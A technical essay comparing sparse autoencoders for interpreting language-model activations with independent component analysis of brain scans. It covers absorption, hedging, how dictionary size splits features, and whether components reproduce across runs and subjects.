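### Why the penalty favours the wrong dictionary

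Suppose a language model represents "animal" by a unit vector a and "dog" by a perpendicular unit vector b. Every dog is an animal, so the activation on a dog token is a + b, while the activation on a cat token is a. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct both activations perfectly with either of two dictionaries.

| Token | Activation | L1 cost with latents along a and b | L1 cost with latents along a and a + b |
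|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | a | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | a + b | 1 + 1 = 2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The penalty is √2 because decoder vectors have length one and a + b has length √2, so the latent along a + b needs an activation of √2. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so the second has the lower loss for any positive λ. But it has no latent for "dog" alone, and its "animal" latent does not activate on dogs.

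The sparsity prior treats "animal" and "dog" firing together as a coincidence between unrelated latents. If the two features were unrelated, encoding both in one latent would barely reduce the sparsity penalty, because rare independent features seldom occur together. Even so, an SAE with spare latents might learn one for "red triangle" in addition to those for "red" and "triangle", a problem that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso mention in *Feature Hedging* (2025).

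Dropping the L1 penalty doesn't remove the incentive to combine features. In a top-k SAE, a dog token uses two of the k active latents if the true features are represented separately, but only one if they are combined, and the SAE can use the freed latent to reduce error elsewhere. A more direct remedy is to let the penalty depend on pairs of latents. *Toward a mechanistic understanding of inference in visual cortex and diffusion models* (2026) adds a learned term ½zᵀMz to the L1 penalty in a sparse coding model of images. If the entry of M for "animal" and "dog" were −m, the penalty for the true features on a dog token would be 2 − m, which is less than the combined latent's √2 once m exceeds about 0.59.

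### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave the name absorption to cases in which a general latent stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its job. They proved that the L1 penalty encourages this whenever one feature occurs only in the presence of another. Let δ measure how much of the general direction the specific latent has taken over, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. In their proof the cost of a token with both features is 2 − δ, which falls to 1, because they let the decoder vector grow longer. With decoder vectors of length one, the cost is

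(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²),

which falls from 2 to √2. It decreases all the way, so their conclusion holds under the usual constraint too.

They then trained SAEs with four latents on artificial data built from four perpendicular features. One feature occurred 25% of the time and the other three 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two, and the common feature's latent switched off whenever the rarer feature was present. The SAE still recovered the two features that remained independent.

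Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the rarer feature appeared without the common one 5% of the time, the common feature's latent still fired on tokens with both features, but with an activation of 0.67 instead of 1.

For a test on real language models, Chanin and colleagues used a property whose correct value they knew, the first letter of a word. One SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". A different latent, which responds to variants of "short", fires on that token instead. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But this second latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

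To check that the model uses this contribution, the experimenters asked Gemma for the first letter of "short" and measured how much its preference for S depended on each latent. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent's decoder vector and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The SAE had therefore preserved the first-letter information, but in a latent that a reader would label "short".

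Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. These included hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma and their own L1 and top-k SAEs for other models. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at a time. They counted a case only if the main latents did not activate at all and a single other latent had a dominant effect, so they probably underestimated how often absorption happens.

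### Hedging between correlated features

Correlated features can also degrade an SAE in a way that has little to do with the sparsity penalty. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging. It happens when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, as is almost certainly true for large language models.

Take two features, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE with a single latent that fires with activation 1 exactly when f₁ is present. When the latent is off, the bias alone has to reconstruct the activation. The squared error is smallest if the bias equals the average activation on those tokens, P(f₂ | not f₁) f₂. When the latent is on, the bias and the decoder vector d should together equal f₁ + P(f₂ | f₁) f₂. Subtracting gives

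d = f₁ + [P(f₂ | f₁) − P(f₂ | not f₁)] f₂.

The best decoder vector is f₁ alone only if the features are independent. Otherwise it also includes a component along the missing feature, which is negative if the two features occur together less often than chance. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained single-latent SAEs on such data, and their results match this pattern.

| Relation between the features | P(f₂ given f₁) | P(f₂ without f₁) | Share of f₂ the formula predicts | What the trained latent contained |
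|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | f₁ only |
| f₂ occurs only with f₁ | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | f₁ and about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Some f₂ with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | A negative amount of f₂ |

The penalty helped only when the features were positively correlated, because mixing f₂ into the latent then makes it fire on extra tokens, which the penalty discourages. With a second latent, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly. Hedging therefore comes from reconstruction error and a shortage of latents, whereas absorption comes from the sparsity penalty and can occur even when a latent is available for every feature.

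To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, the same group added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If the old latents had contained pieces of features that the new ones learned, the old decoder vectors should have shifted along the new ones. They shifted more along the new decoder vectors than along random directions. The shift was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536. In one case, an older latent for the HTML attribute "rel" lost part of the direction of a new latent for stylesheet links, which use that attribute.

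Making an SAE smaller to reduce absorption thus increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs, which train each of several nested groups of latents to reconstruct the activation on its own, face the same trade-off. The small inner groups resist absorption because a general latent with gaps would reconstruct badly, but they hedge as any small SAE does. For a general feature and its special cases, the two errors push the encoder in opposite directions. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso made the errors nearly cancel in a toy model by adjusting the weight on the inner group. They improved several benchmark scores on Gemma with a similar adjustment, but they don't expect one setting to suit every feature.

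An SAE with enough latents can still learn the wrong features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 50 latents and a limit of 11 active latents recovered every feature, so correlation alone did not prevent recovery. With a limit of 5, the SAE mixed correlated features together and reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary did under the same limit, with a squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. In a smaller experiment, they started training from the true features with a limit slightly too low, and training moved the SAE away from those features.

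Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given level of sparsity, but in this experiment, that comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

### A test with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder recovery problem in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. Every feature was equally common in one version, while in the other, frequencies ranged from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in 100, which is closer to the long tail that researchers see in real SAE latents. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true values.

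They tested TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The first two are the top-k and learned-threshold SAEs described earlier. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. The last column of the table gives the average cosine similarity between each true feature and the closest decoder vector. It comes from a separate benchmark with correlated features, for SAEs with a target of 20 active latents.

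| SAE type | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, unequal frequencies | Average similarity, correlated features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 |
| BatchTopK | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.32 |
| JumpReLU | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 |
| Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 |

With unequal frequencies, all four designs captured about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction did not reveal that TopK had found several times as many features. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. The frequencies Korznikov and colleagues chose help explain how so few features could capture that much variance, because the most common 9% account for nearly 60% of all feature occurrences.

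The features in the main experiment occurred independently, so the hidden independence assumption can't explain these failures. The features were also sparse and combined linearly, as SAEs assume. ICA similarly failed to separate independent components in the box simulations. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its strict limit on the number of active features for every token allows fewer alternative solutions.

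Calhoun and colleagues objected to the box simulations because the boxes' histograms didn't suit the algorithms being tested. A similar question is whether the artificial activations resemble real ones. The version with equal frequencies clearly doesn't, and it produced both the best and the worst results.

The artificial space may also be unusually crowded. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√n. With 20 features active in 100 dimensions, the others together add interference of about √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 times a typical feature's strength to the reading of any one feature. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions. If about 200 features were active in it at once, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments suggest, the same calculation gives about 0.3. The comparison is rough because real features don't point in random directions, but it suggests the test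 may be harder than the real problem in this respect.

The artificial data is also unrealistic because its features are independent. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that correlations would only make recovery harder. On the benchmark with correlated features, TopK again performed best, and raising the target from 20 to 100 active latents improved every design.

Korznikov and colleagues nevertheless suspect that TopK's advantage is limited to artificial data, because on Gemma, trained TopK SAEs scored little better than versions with randomly fixed parts. But that comparison relies on the standard scores, which they consider inadequate for detecting true features, so it can't settle whether TopK finds more of Gemma's features than other designs do.

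### Measuring sparsity in real activations

The most direct way to check the sparsity assumption is to estimate how many features are active on a typical token. Deng, Tao and Benton tried this in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) using sparse coding, which optimises the coefficients for each activation directly instead of training an encoder to predict them. They divided the final loss by λ times the average size of the largest coefficient. If k features are active with equal strength and the reconstruction is perfect, the loss is λ times k times that strength, so the estimate equals k, and any reconstruction error raises it.

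On artificial sparse data, this measure was close to the true number of active features up to about 20 and then levelled off. It also distinguished sparse data from three kinds of data that weren't sparse combinations of features. Deng and colleagues then applied it to the token embeddings of small models from the BERT, TinyStories and GPT families. These embeddings are the vectors a model looks up for each token before processing any context. By this measure, all were much sparser than Gaussian data, with values in the range where it had been accurate on artificial data. In four BERT models every layer appeared sparse, especially the first and last.

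This is evidence for sparsity, but the numbers estimate how many features are active only if activations are sparse sums of features. Deng and colleagues also warn that the measure may fail when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sparse sums then begin to look Gaussian. The superposition hypothesis predicts many more features than dimensions, so the measure may be least reliable in the models where researchers most want to use SAEs.

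Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated the correct number of active latents indirectly, from the similarity between an SAE's decoder vectors. When an SAE mixes correlated features, its decoder vectors share components and so become more similar to one another. In their artificial data, the average similarity was lowest when the SAE had the correct number of active latents. They therefore trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and varied the target number of active latents per token. In both models, similarity rose sharply when the target fell below about 200. SAEs with targets near 200 were also best at picking out known concepts with a few latents.

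If 200 is roughly right, many public SAEs are too sparse, since targets below 100 are common. But the estimate assumes that true features are nearly perpendicular, and some of the similarity curves were almost flat over a wide range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out targets that are clearly too low. There may be no single correct number. At a target of 750 on Gemma, some latents appeared to become purer while others became more mixed. Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupy more dimensions later in a text, which also suggests that the right number changes from token to token.

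## How the chosen number of components splits them

An SAE depends on how many latents may be active on each token and on the dictionary size, which is the counterpart of ICA's model order. Analysts have to choose this number before they see any components. When they choose a larger one, several narrower components often replace one that looked like a natural unit.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues recount the best-known case from language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Base64 is a code that writes arbitrary data as a string of characters. A small SAE had one latent for such strings, while a larger SAE had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. It isn't obvious whether the language model has one base64 feature, three, or some other arrangement that neither SAE matches. Neuroscientists had already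 spent years on the same question about brain networks.

### Splitting, discovery, recombination and overfitting

A component splits when several narrower ones replace it and together cover roughly what it covered. For example, a latent for punctuation might split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks.

Adding components can also lead to discovery, where a new component accounts for something the smaller analysis missed. Reconstruction error helps distinguish discovery from splitting. If the new component is a discovery, the smaller analysis should have had unusually high reconstruction error on the samples where that component is active.

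In recombination, a new component takes parts from two or more old ones, so the analysis with more components isn't a refinement of the one with fewer. A family tree that gives every component a single parent will misrepresent how the two analyses are related. In overfitting, a component describes noise peculiar to the data at hand. It can look like a split or a discovery, but it shouldn't reappear in new data.

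ICA and SAEs also split components for different reasons. In ICA, a higher order keeps more PCA dimensions, so the algorithm works with more of the recording. The components' time courses must be linearly independent, so ICA can separate two brain regions only if their signals differ within the dimensions kept. An ICA split therefore reflects some difference in the recording, even if that difference is only noise. An SAE receives the whole activation vector whatever its dictionary size, and it can split a latent just because narrower latents incur a smaller sparsity penalty.

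### Brain networks at different model orders

Abou‐Elseoud, Starck and colleagues (2010), in *The effect of model order selection in group PICA*, analysed resting-state scans of 55 healthy volunteers. They ran group ICA, which pools the scans of all volunteers, 100 times to find components that recurred across runs. According to Wang and Li (2015), in *Dimensionality of ICA in resting-state fMRI investigated by feature optimized classification*, the 2010 study found that around 70 components gave a more detailed picture of brain networks, while using more than 100 made the results less repeatable. In a follow-up, Abou Elseoud, Littow and colleagues (2011), in *Group-ICA Model Order Highlights Patterns of Functional Brain Connectivity*, noted that the number of components can change the shape of the networks and how they divide into sub-networks.

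In *Functional Subdivision of Group-ICA Results of fMRI Data Collected during Cinema Viewing*, Pamilo, Malinen and colleagues (2012) tested whether networks split into functional units or split arbitrarily. They analysed scans of 15 people watching *At Land*, a 15-minute silent film from 1944. They ran ICA with 10, 20 and 40 components, and with 58, the number suggested by an automatic criterion. They followed three networks: the dorsal attention network, which helps people direct their attention; the default mode network, which becomes less active during tasks; and the sensorimotor network, which deals with movement and touch. The table shows how many components they needed to cover each network.

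| Network | Order 10 | Order 20 | Order 40 | Order 58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsal attention | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Default mode | 1, possibly 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Sensorimotor | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The sensorimotor network seems to appear as a new component at order 20 and then split at order 40. The attention network is messier. At order 20, one component held the classic attention areas and another held mainly visual areas. At order 40, a component on the right side of the brain combined parts of both. At order 58, two components covered the attention areas and three covered the mainly visual component. The analysis at order 40 doesn't fit the tidy tree of splits that would appear if only orders 20 and 58 were compared.

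Pamilo and colleagues concluded that the networks had split into functionally sensible pieces because the pieces matched earlier findings. For example, the default mode network divided into a front part that other studies had linked to thinking about oneself and a rear part linked to memory. Matching earlier findings is a fairly easy test to pass, because the brain imaging literature is so large that researchers could find a function in it for many possible divisions. The researchers also picked the components at orders 40 and 58 by eye so that together they resembled the maps at order 20, which would make any split look cleaner.

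They also mention a more informative preliminary result. Fourteen other people rated how much of a sense of touch the film gave them, and their ratings followed one of the four sensorimotor components at order 40. If the other three did not, the split had separated areas that behaved differently during the film.

The sensorimotor component at order 20 included hearing areas, although the film was silent. Part of the auditory cortex stayed joined to a touch area even at higher orders, where a split might have been expected. The two areas face each other across a fold in the brain, so the map may have spilled over from one to the other. Pamilo and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the images evoked sounds, such as those of breaking waves.

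Wang and Li followed components more closely, extracting between 20 and 100 from each of five public sets of resting scans. They trained a classifier to sort the components into brain networks and artefacts. On average, about 35% were networks and 65% were artefacts, and both counts grew almost in proportion to the total number of components. If the brain had a fixed number of networks for ICA to find, the network count should have levelled off. It did so in only one dataset, at around 70 components. When human raters sorted the components from that dataset, increasing the total from 50 to 70 added 6 networks and 14 artefacts, and increasing it from 70 to 90 added 3 networks and 17 artefacts.

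The steady growth elsewhere includes both fragments of networks that ICA split and newly discovered networks. Wang and Li's raters looked for compact maps that peaked in grey matter, with slow fluctuations over time, and a fragment of a network can meet these criteria as well as the whole network does.

Adding a single component changed most of the others when there were fewer than about 33, but only a few when there were more than 40. In one dataset, the motor network split once, at 30 components, and the default mode network lost a front part at 40 and a lower part at 80. A visual network stayed whole throughout. Staying whole is not a reliable sign that a component is real. A component caused by head motion was as steady as the primary visual network, while the default mode network, one of the best-established networks in the field, was as changeable as an artefact from the fluid around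 the brain.

*ICA model order selection of task co-activation networks* (Ray, McKay and colleagues, 2013) applied ICA to published results instead of raw scans. The results came from the BrainMap database, which lists where activity peaked in 8,637 experiments and labels each experiment using 75 types of task and 50 types of mental process. Ray and colleagues ran ICA with 20 to 200 components, in steps of ten, and measured how neatly the 125 labels clustered by the components they were associated with. The score varied only between 0.44 and 0.52, with peaks at 20 and 70 components. They found the components interpretable at every setting and recommended using several settings rather than choosing one.

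The case for 70 in particular is weak. Order 50 had one of the two lowest scores in the full data, but repeating the analysis on random subsets with 90% of the experiments gave roughly level scores from 50 to 70. Another clustering rule barely distinguished between orders.

Ray and colleagues also traced how 18 networks at order 20 became 65 at order 70. Three visual networks became nine, which were still engaged by similar tasks. Five networks for emotion and bodily sensation became 20, which formed two new groups. One group was associated with inner states such as anxiety, and the other with physical functions such as pain and bladder control. Each group drew on nearly all five original networks, so the new groups did not follow the original division into five. However, the tracing method could not show whether any single new component combined parts of several old ones, because it assigned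 each new component to the one old component it correlated with most.

### Formulas for choosing the order

Researchers have tried to avoid choosing an arbitrary number of components by using formulas such as the Akaike information criterion and minimum description length (MDL). A model scores better for fitting the data and worse for each extra parameter. Simple versions assume that noise is uncorrelated across measurements. This is false for fMRI, and Wang and Li note that such formulas tend to overestimate the number of components.

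The formulas also give conflicting estimates. For one dataset, *Snowball ICA* reports estimates of 16 components from MDL, 648 from a method called LAP, and 806 and 830 from two other methods. Sixteen components retained 22% of the variance and 830 retained 71%.

Better criteria for choosing the number of components can still be useful. *Robust Data Driven Model Order Estimation for Independent Component Analysis of fMRI* compares five methods and finds that the best one keeps the principal components that stay stable when the data are resampled. With that method, ICA could repeatedly detect responses to touch on single digits that raised the signal by as little as 0.4%. In *Identification of Homogeneous Subgroups from Resting-State fMRI Data*, two formulas gave estimates of about 72 and 77 components for data from 91 people. The researchers then ran ICA 300 times at each of many component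 counts, compared how consistent the runs were, and used 100 components.

These methods help researchers decide how much of a recording ICA can analyse reliably, but they don't determine the scale at which the brain is organised. Wang and Li point out that the estimates depend on noise and preprocessing rather than directly on physiology. *Controversies and progress on standardization of large-scale brain network nomenclature* accordingly treats group ICA as tunable, from single regions up to brain-wide networks. *Extracting functional networks with spatial independent component analysis* recommends exploring a range of orders instead of trusting a fixed cutoff.

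*Multi-model order spatially constrained ICA reveals highly replicable group differences* describes a schizophrenia study that combined several orders, using data from more than 1,600 people. Combining them revealed replicable group differences that a single order would have missed and improved the detection of schizophrenia. Components at different orders evidently carry different information, although a component can help with diagnosis without being a unit of the brain.

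### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues developed a direct test, which they call stitching, to tell discovery from splitting in SAEs. They add a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, which is now included twice. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they treated a latent as novel if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder vector in the smaller SAE.

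They applied this to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and to two for Gemma-2-2B. In the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close match in the smaller one. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 2.70 where this latent was inactive and 3.29 where it was active, a gap twice as large as the larger SAE's. On average, the errors followed a similar pattern for all 657 latents. This is good evidence that the larger SAE had discovered something the smaller one left out.

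The remaining latents resembled ones in the smaller SAE. Some were ordinary splits, but others resembled several of these at once, as in the film study's merged attention component. Leask and colleagues explain this with a made-up model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one, which makes the larger dictionary sparser but adds no new information.

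### A parent feature and three children

The pressure to split can be worked out exactly in a small example. Suppose a language model represents punctuation marks by adding a general direction p to a specific one: c₁ for a comma, c₂ for a full stop and c₃ for a question mark. All four vectors have length one and are perpendicular, and the three marks are equally common. The activations are

x_i = p + c_i, for i = 1, 2, 3,

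and each has a squared length of 2. Assume that punctuation is a small part of the text, so that the bias stays near zero and can't take over p, and ignore the slight shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes.

With only one latent for punctuation, the best decoder vector points along the average activation,

m = p + (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3.

Since x_i · m and ‖m‖² both equal 4/3, the SAE reconstructs every mark as m. The squared error is 2 − 4/3 = 2/3, which is a third of each mark's squared length. The table compares this error with the errors for larger dictionaries.

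| Decoder vectors point along | Latents | Active per mark | Squared length unexplained | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.15 |
| One mark, and the average of the other two | 2 | 1 | 1/6 | 1.29 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| p, c₁, c₂ and c₃ | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The four-vector dictionary matches the language model, but the three split latents reconstruct the activations just as well, with fewer latents, fewer of them active, and a lower penalty. The SAE would therefore still learn the three split latents if it had a fourth available. With only two latents, one punctuation mark gets its own and the other two share, and all three possible groupings have the same loss. A researcher who finds a "comma" latent and an "end of sentence" latent might think the division is meaningful, even though a different random initialization could have grouped the comma with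 the question mark.

A second, flat language model could have no general representation of punctuation and instead give each mark its own direction, where these directions happen to lie 60° apart. In the hierarchical model, the vectors p + c₁ and p + c₂ are also 60° apart, because their dot product is 1 and each has length √2. If the flat model's vectors have the same length, the two models' activations are identical. An SAE trained on either would learn the same latents, so we can't tell from how those latents split which model they came from.

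### Why optimal dictionaries split hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, proves that this happens in general under an L1 penalty. Dorrell considers any two latents in an optimal dictionary, with an angle θ between their decoder vectors, and rescales the second latent's activation z to (z − z̄)/z̄, where z̄ is its average, so that −1 means it is off. Then −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest values that the rescaled activation takes on tokens where the first latent is off. Otherwise a small change to the dictionary would lower the loss.

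Suppose the first latent represents punctuation and the second represents commas. Whenever the punctuation latent is off, the comma latent is off too, so the comma latent's rescaled value is always −1. The condition becomes −cos θ = −1, so the two decoder vectors must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general latent and a distinct latent that fires only when the general one does. Splitting avoids this conflict by removing the general latent, while absorption silences it on cases that a specific latent covers.

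Dorrell tested the condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small and found no violations among 14 million pairs of latents. The same SAE did violate the condition on computer code and on French and German text, which differed from its training data, so the test could have failed. In French, a latent for French loanwords fired every time a certain grammatical latent did. The objective would thus produce the observed absence of nested latents on ordinary English text whether or not GPT-2 has nested features.

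The splitting also has no natural end. If two latents with different decoder vectors are active on a token, a single latent pointing straight at that token's activation could replace them with a lower L1 penalty, because one vector is shorter than the combined length of two vectors in different directions that add up to it. With unlimited latents, there is always an optimal dictionary that gives every data point its own latent, except that points on the same ray from the bias can share one and points close to the bias may need none. Under this objective, a growing SAE would eventually become something like a list of its training examples, rather than reveal the model's true features as researchers had once conjectured.

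Real SAEs are far from that limit. Leask and colleagues trained theirs on 300 million tokens, and the largest had fewer than 100,000 latents. Dorrell's results also concern plain L1 dictionary learning, without the constraints of a particular encoder. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for an optimum.

### Nested dictionaries

If the objective causes the splitting, changing the objective might prevent it. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest containing 2,048. Each group has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so if an early latent doesn't fire on commas, a latent outside its group can't make up for it in that group's reconstruction.

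The method did preserve general latents. With an average of 40 active latents per token, a standard SAE needed three latents to capture the first letter of a word, and the Matryoshka SAE needed one. The absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed slightly less well, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. On most benchmarks, Matryoshka SAEs also improved or held steady as Bussmann and colleagues enlarged the dictionary, while other designs often got worse.

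In the punctuation example, an inner group with one latent would learn m, and later latents would add the difference between m and each mark. The SAE would then have a general punctuation latent, but it would only approximate p, since the cosine similarity between m and p is about 0.87. The flat model would yield the same latent, even though it has no general punctuation feature. Matryoshka training allows a hierarchy in the dictionary but can't establish that the model has one, and the researchers choose where the levels fall. The first-letter result is stronger evidence because Bussmann and colleagues located the letter information independently, with classifiers trained on the raw activations.

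### Inferring units from splits

An SAE can split a real component, as it does with p in the hierarchical punctuation model, so some readers are wrong to conclude from splitting that the original component wasn't real. Splitting does undermine the claim that an SAE of any particular size has found the model's definitive list of units. Leask and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Their novel latents show that smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and because latents change with dictionary size, it is hard to call any dictionary unique.

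"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be divided further by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder vectors of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, about four of which were active for each decoder vector. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as science, famous people and Germany. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

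The parts are therefore meaningful, but they account for only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. The flat punctuation model also shows that vectors can share a direction even if the language model never uses it separately. The meta-SAE shows that the Einstein latent shares parts with other latents, but it does not show that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task, much as Ray and colleagues advised for brain scans.

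Sensible splits are weak evidence that a component belongs to a real hierarchy. The flat model's activations split into commas, full stops and question marks because these are different inputs, and a reader would find that division sensible too. *Brain Connectivity Analysis* cites evidence that the brain's modular organisation resembles the hierarchy of components at different ICA orders. That resemblance may still be real, but sensible splits do little to establish it.

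Telling the two punctuation models apart requires new inputs or an intervention. A researcher could estimate p from the three marks and check whether a semicolon also activates it. It should under the hierarchical model, but there is no particular reason to expect this under the flat model. A stronger test is to remove p from the activations and observe the model's output. Under the hierarchical model, this should remove the effects common to all punctuation and leave comma-specific effects intact. Under the flat model, if commas are detected by reading along x₁, removing p would halve that reading and weaken the comma-specific effects too.

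A similar check can support the narrower latents. The latent for digits in base64 text makes another digit less likely to come next, because the tokeniser would usually have merged two adjacent digits into one token. The split between letters and digits therefore matches a difference in what the model predicts, although the model might also use a general base64 feature.

Researchers can use brain scans to look for conditions in which the pieces of a split network behave differently. The touch ratings from the film study are a start, but the evidence would be more convincing if researchers first predicted which piece should respond to touch, then tested that prediction on new viewers watching a different film.

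## Whether the same components come back when the analysis is repeated

Scanning new viewers as they watch a new film is expensive, so researchers more often repeat an analysis with smaller changes. They may call a component reproducible after any of the repetitions below, but each tests something different.

| What changes | In fMRI | For an SAE | Why a component might not come back |
|---|---|---|---|
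| Random start | Rerun ICA on the same scans | Retrain with new initial weights | The algorithm settled on another solution |
| Sample of data | Redraw the scans at random | Train on different text | There was too little data |
| System | Scan other people | Use another language model | The component is peculiar to one brain or model |
| Algorithm | Replace FastICA with Infomax | Replace top-k with an L1 penalty | The component depends on the method's assumptions |

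Most studies of SAE reproducibility change only the random start. This is the easiest test to pass, because the data, the language model and the training objective all stay the same.

ICA can return different components from different random starts, even though in theory it has a unique answer. *A Simple and Objective Method for Reproducible Resting State Network (RSN) Detection* (Pendse, Borsook and Becerra, 2011) gives several reasons. Real scans don't follow the ICA model exactly, algorithms only approximate mutual information, and the approximation can have many local optima. Noise and too high a model order make the estimates even less stable. SAE training also has many local optima.

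### How ICASSO scores a component

ICASSO is the standard software for checking whether ICA components recur. Himberg and Hyvärinen, in *ICASSO*, describe the procedure, which works as follows.

1. Run ICA many times, each time from a new random start, on a bootstrap sample (a sample of the data drawn with replacement), or both.
2. Pool the components from all runs and compute the absolute correlation |r| between every pair. The sign doesn't matter because ICA can't determine it.
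3. Group similar components by repeatedly merging the two clusters whose members are most similar on average. The user decides when to stop, usually when there are as many clusters as components in one run.
4. Score each cluster by its quality index, I_q, which is the average |r| between its members minus the average |r| between its members and all other components. A perfectly compact, isolated cluster scores 1.
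5. Keep the most central member of each cluster, called the centrotype, as the final estimate.

Himberg and Hyvärinen tried this on a two-minute recording of the brain's magnetic field, with 15 runs of 20 components each. The two most stable components came from eye movements and the third from the heartbeat. The fourth was also very stable, but nobody knew what it was. The fifth and sixth came from the volunteer biting, and the seventh from a digital watch. The index should rank these artefacts highly because they are strong, distinct signals, but this means a high score doesn't distinguish a brain network from an artefact.

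A middling score can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose 18 of 20 components recur perfectly, while the other two always span the same plane but ICA picks their axes within it at random. Clustering would sort these axes into two groups, each covering roughly a quarter turn. The average |r| would be 8/π² ≈ 0.81 within a group and about 0.02 with everything outside it, so both groups would have an I_q of about 0.8. According to *Data-driven analysis of kappa opioid receptor binding in major depressive disorder*, earlier brain-imaging studies counted components above 0.8 as reliable. The two arbitrary axes would therefore score close to that threshold, even though the plane they span recurs perfectly.

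With enough data, almost any component can look stable. In *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, Wylie, Kronberg and colleagues (2021) ran ICASSO on bootstrap samples of scans from 1,084 people, extracting between 2 and 300 components. The median stability score (I_q) stayed above 0.95 throughout, and every component's score was statistically significant. But some components lay mainly in white matter or fluid, and others were spikes a few voxels wide that probably came from overfitting. Some of the lowest scores seemed to belong to networks that were about to split, appearing whole in some samples and in parts in others.

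A conclusion drawn from the components can also be less stable than the components themselves. *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks* ran the whole ICASSO procedure four times on magnetic recordings, for each of several frequency bands, to find which band best matched each known fMRI network. The correlations varied so much between repetitions that choosing a best band seemed arbitrary.

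### From one brain to another

Finding the same components in different people is a much harder test. In *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency*, Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2013) extracted 48 components from each of ten people at rest. They estimated how similar two people's maps would be by chance if ICA had returned random rotations, which accounts for the smoothness of real maps. Only 149 of the 480 components (31%) were similar enough to join a cluster, and the average cluster contained components from about four people. With 75 components per person, 49% joined a cluster. Some clusters resembled well-known motor and hearing networks, but others were artefacts, and Hyvärinen and Ramkumar stress that their test does not favour brain activity over artefacts.

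Pendse and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling the components among runs before matching them. When they ran ICA separately on 23 people, four established networks recurred significantly and two fell just short of significance. When they ran it on 50 random groups of five people from the same 23, they found eight established networks and six others. Pooling five people probably averages out differences between individuals. But two such groups share about one person on average, so some of the extra agreement may come from reusing the same scans.

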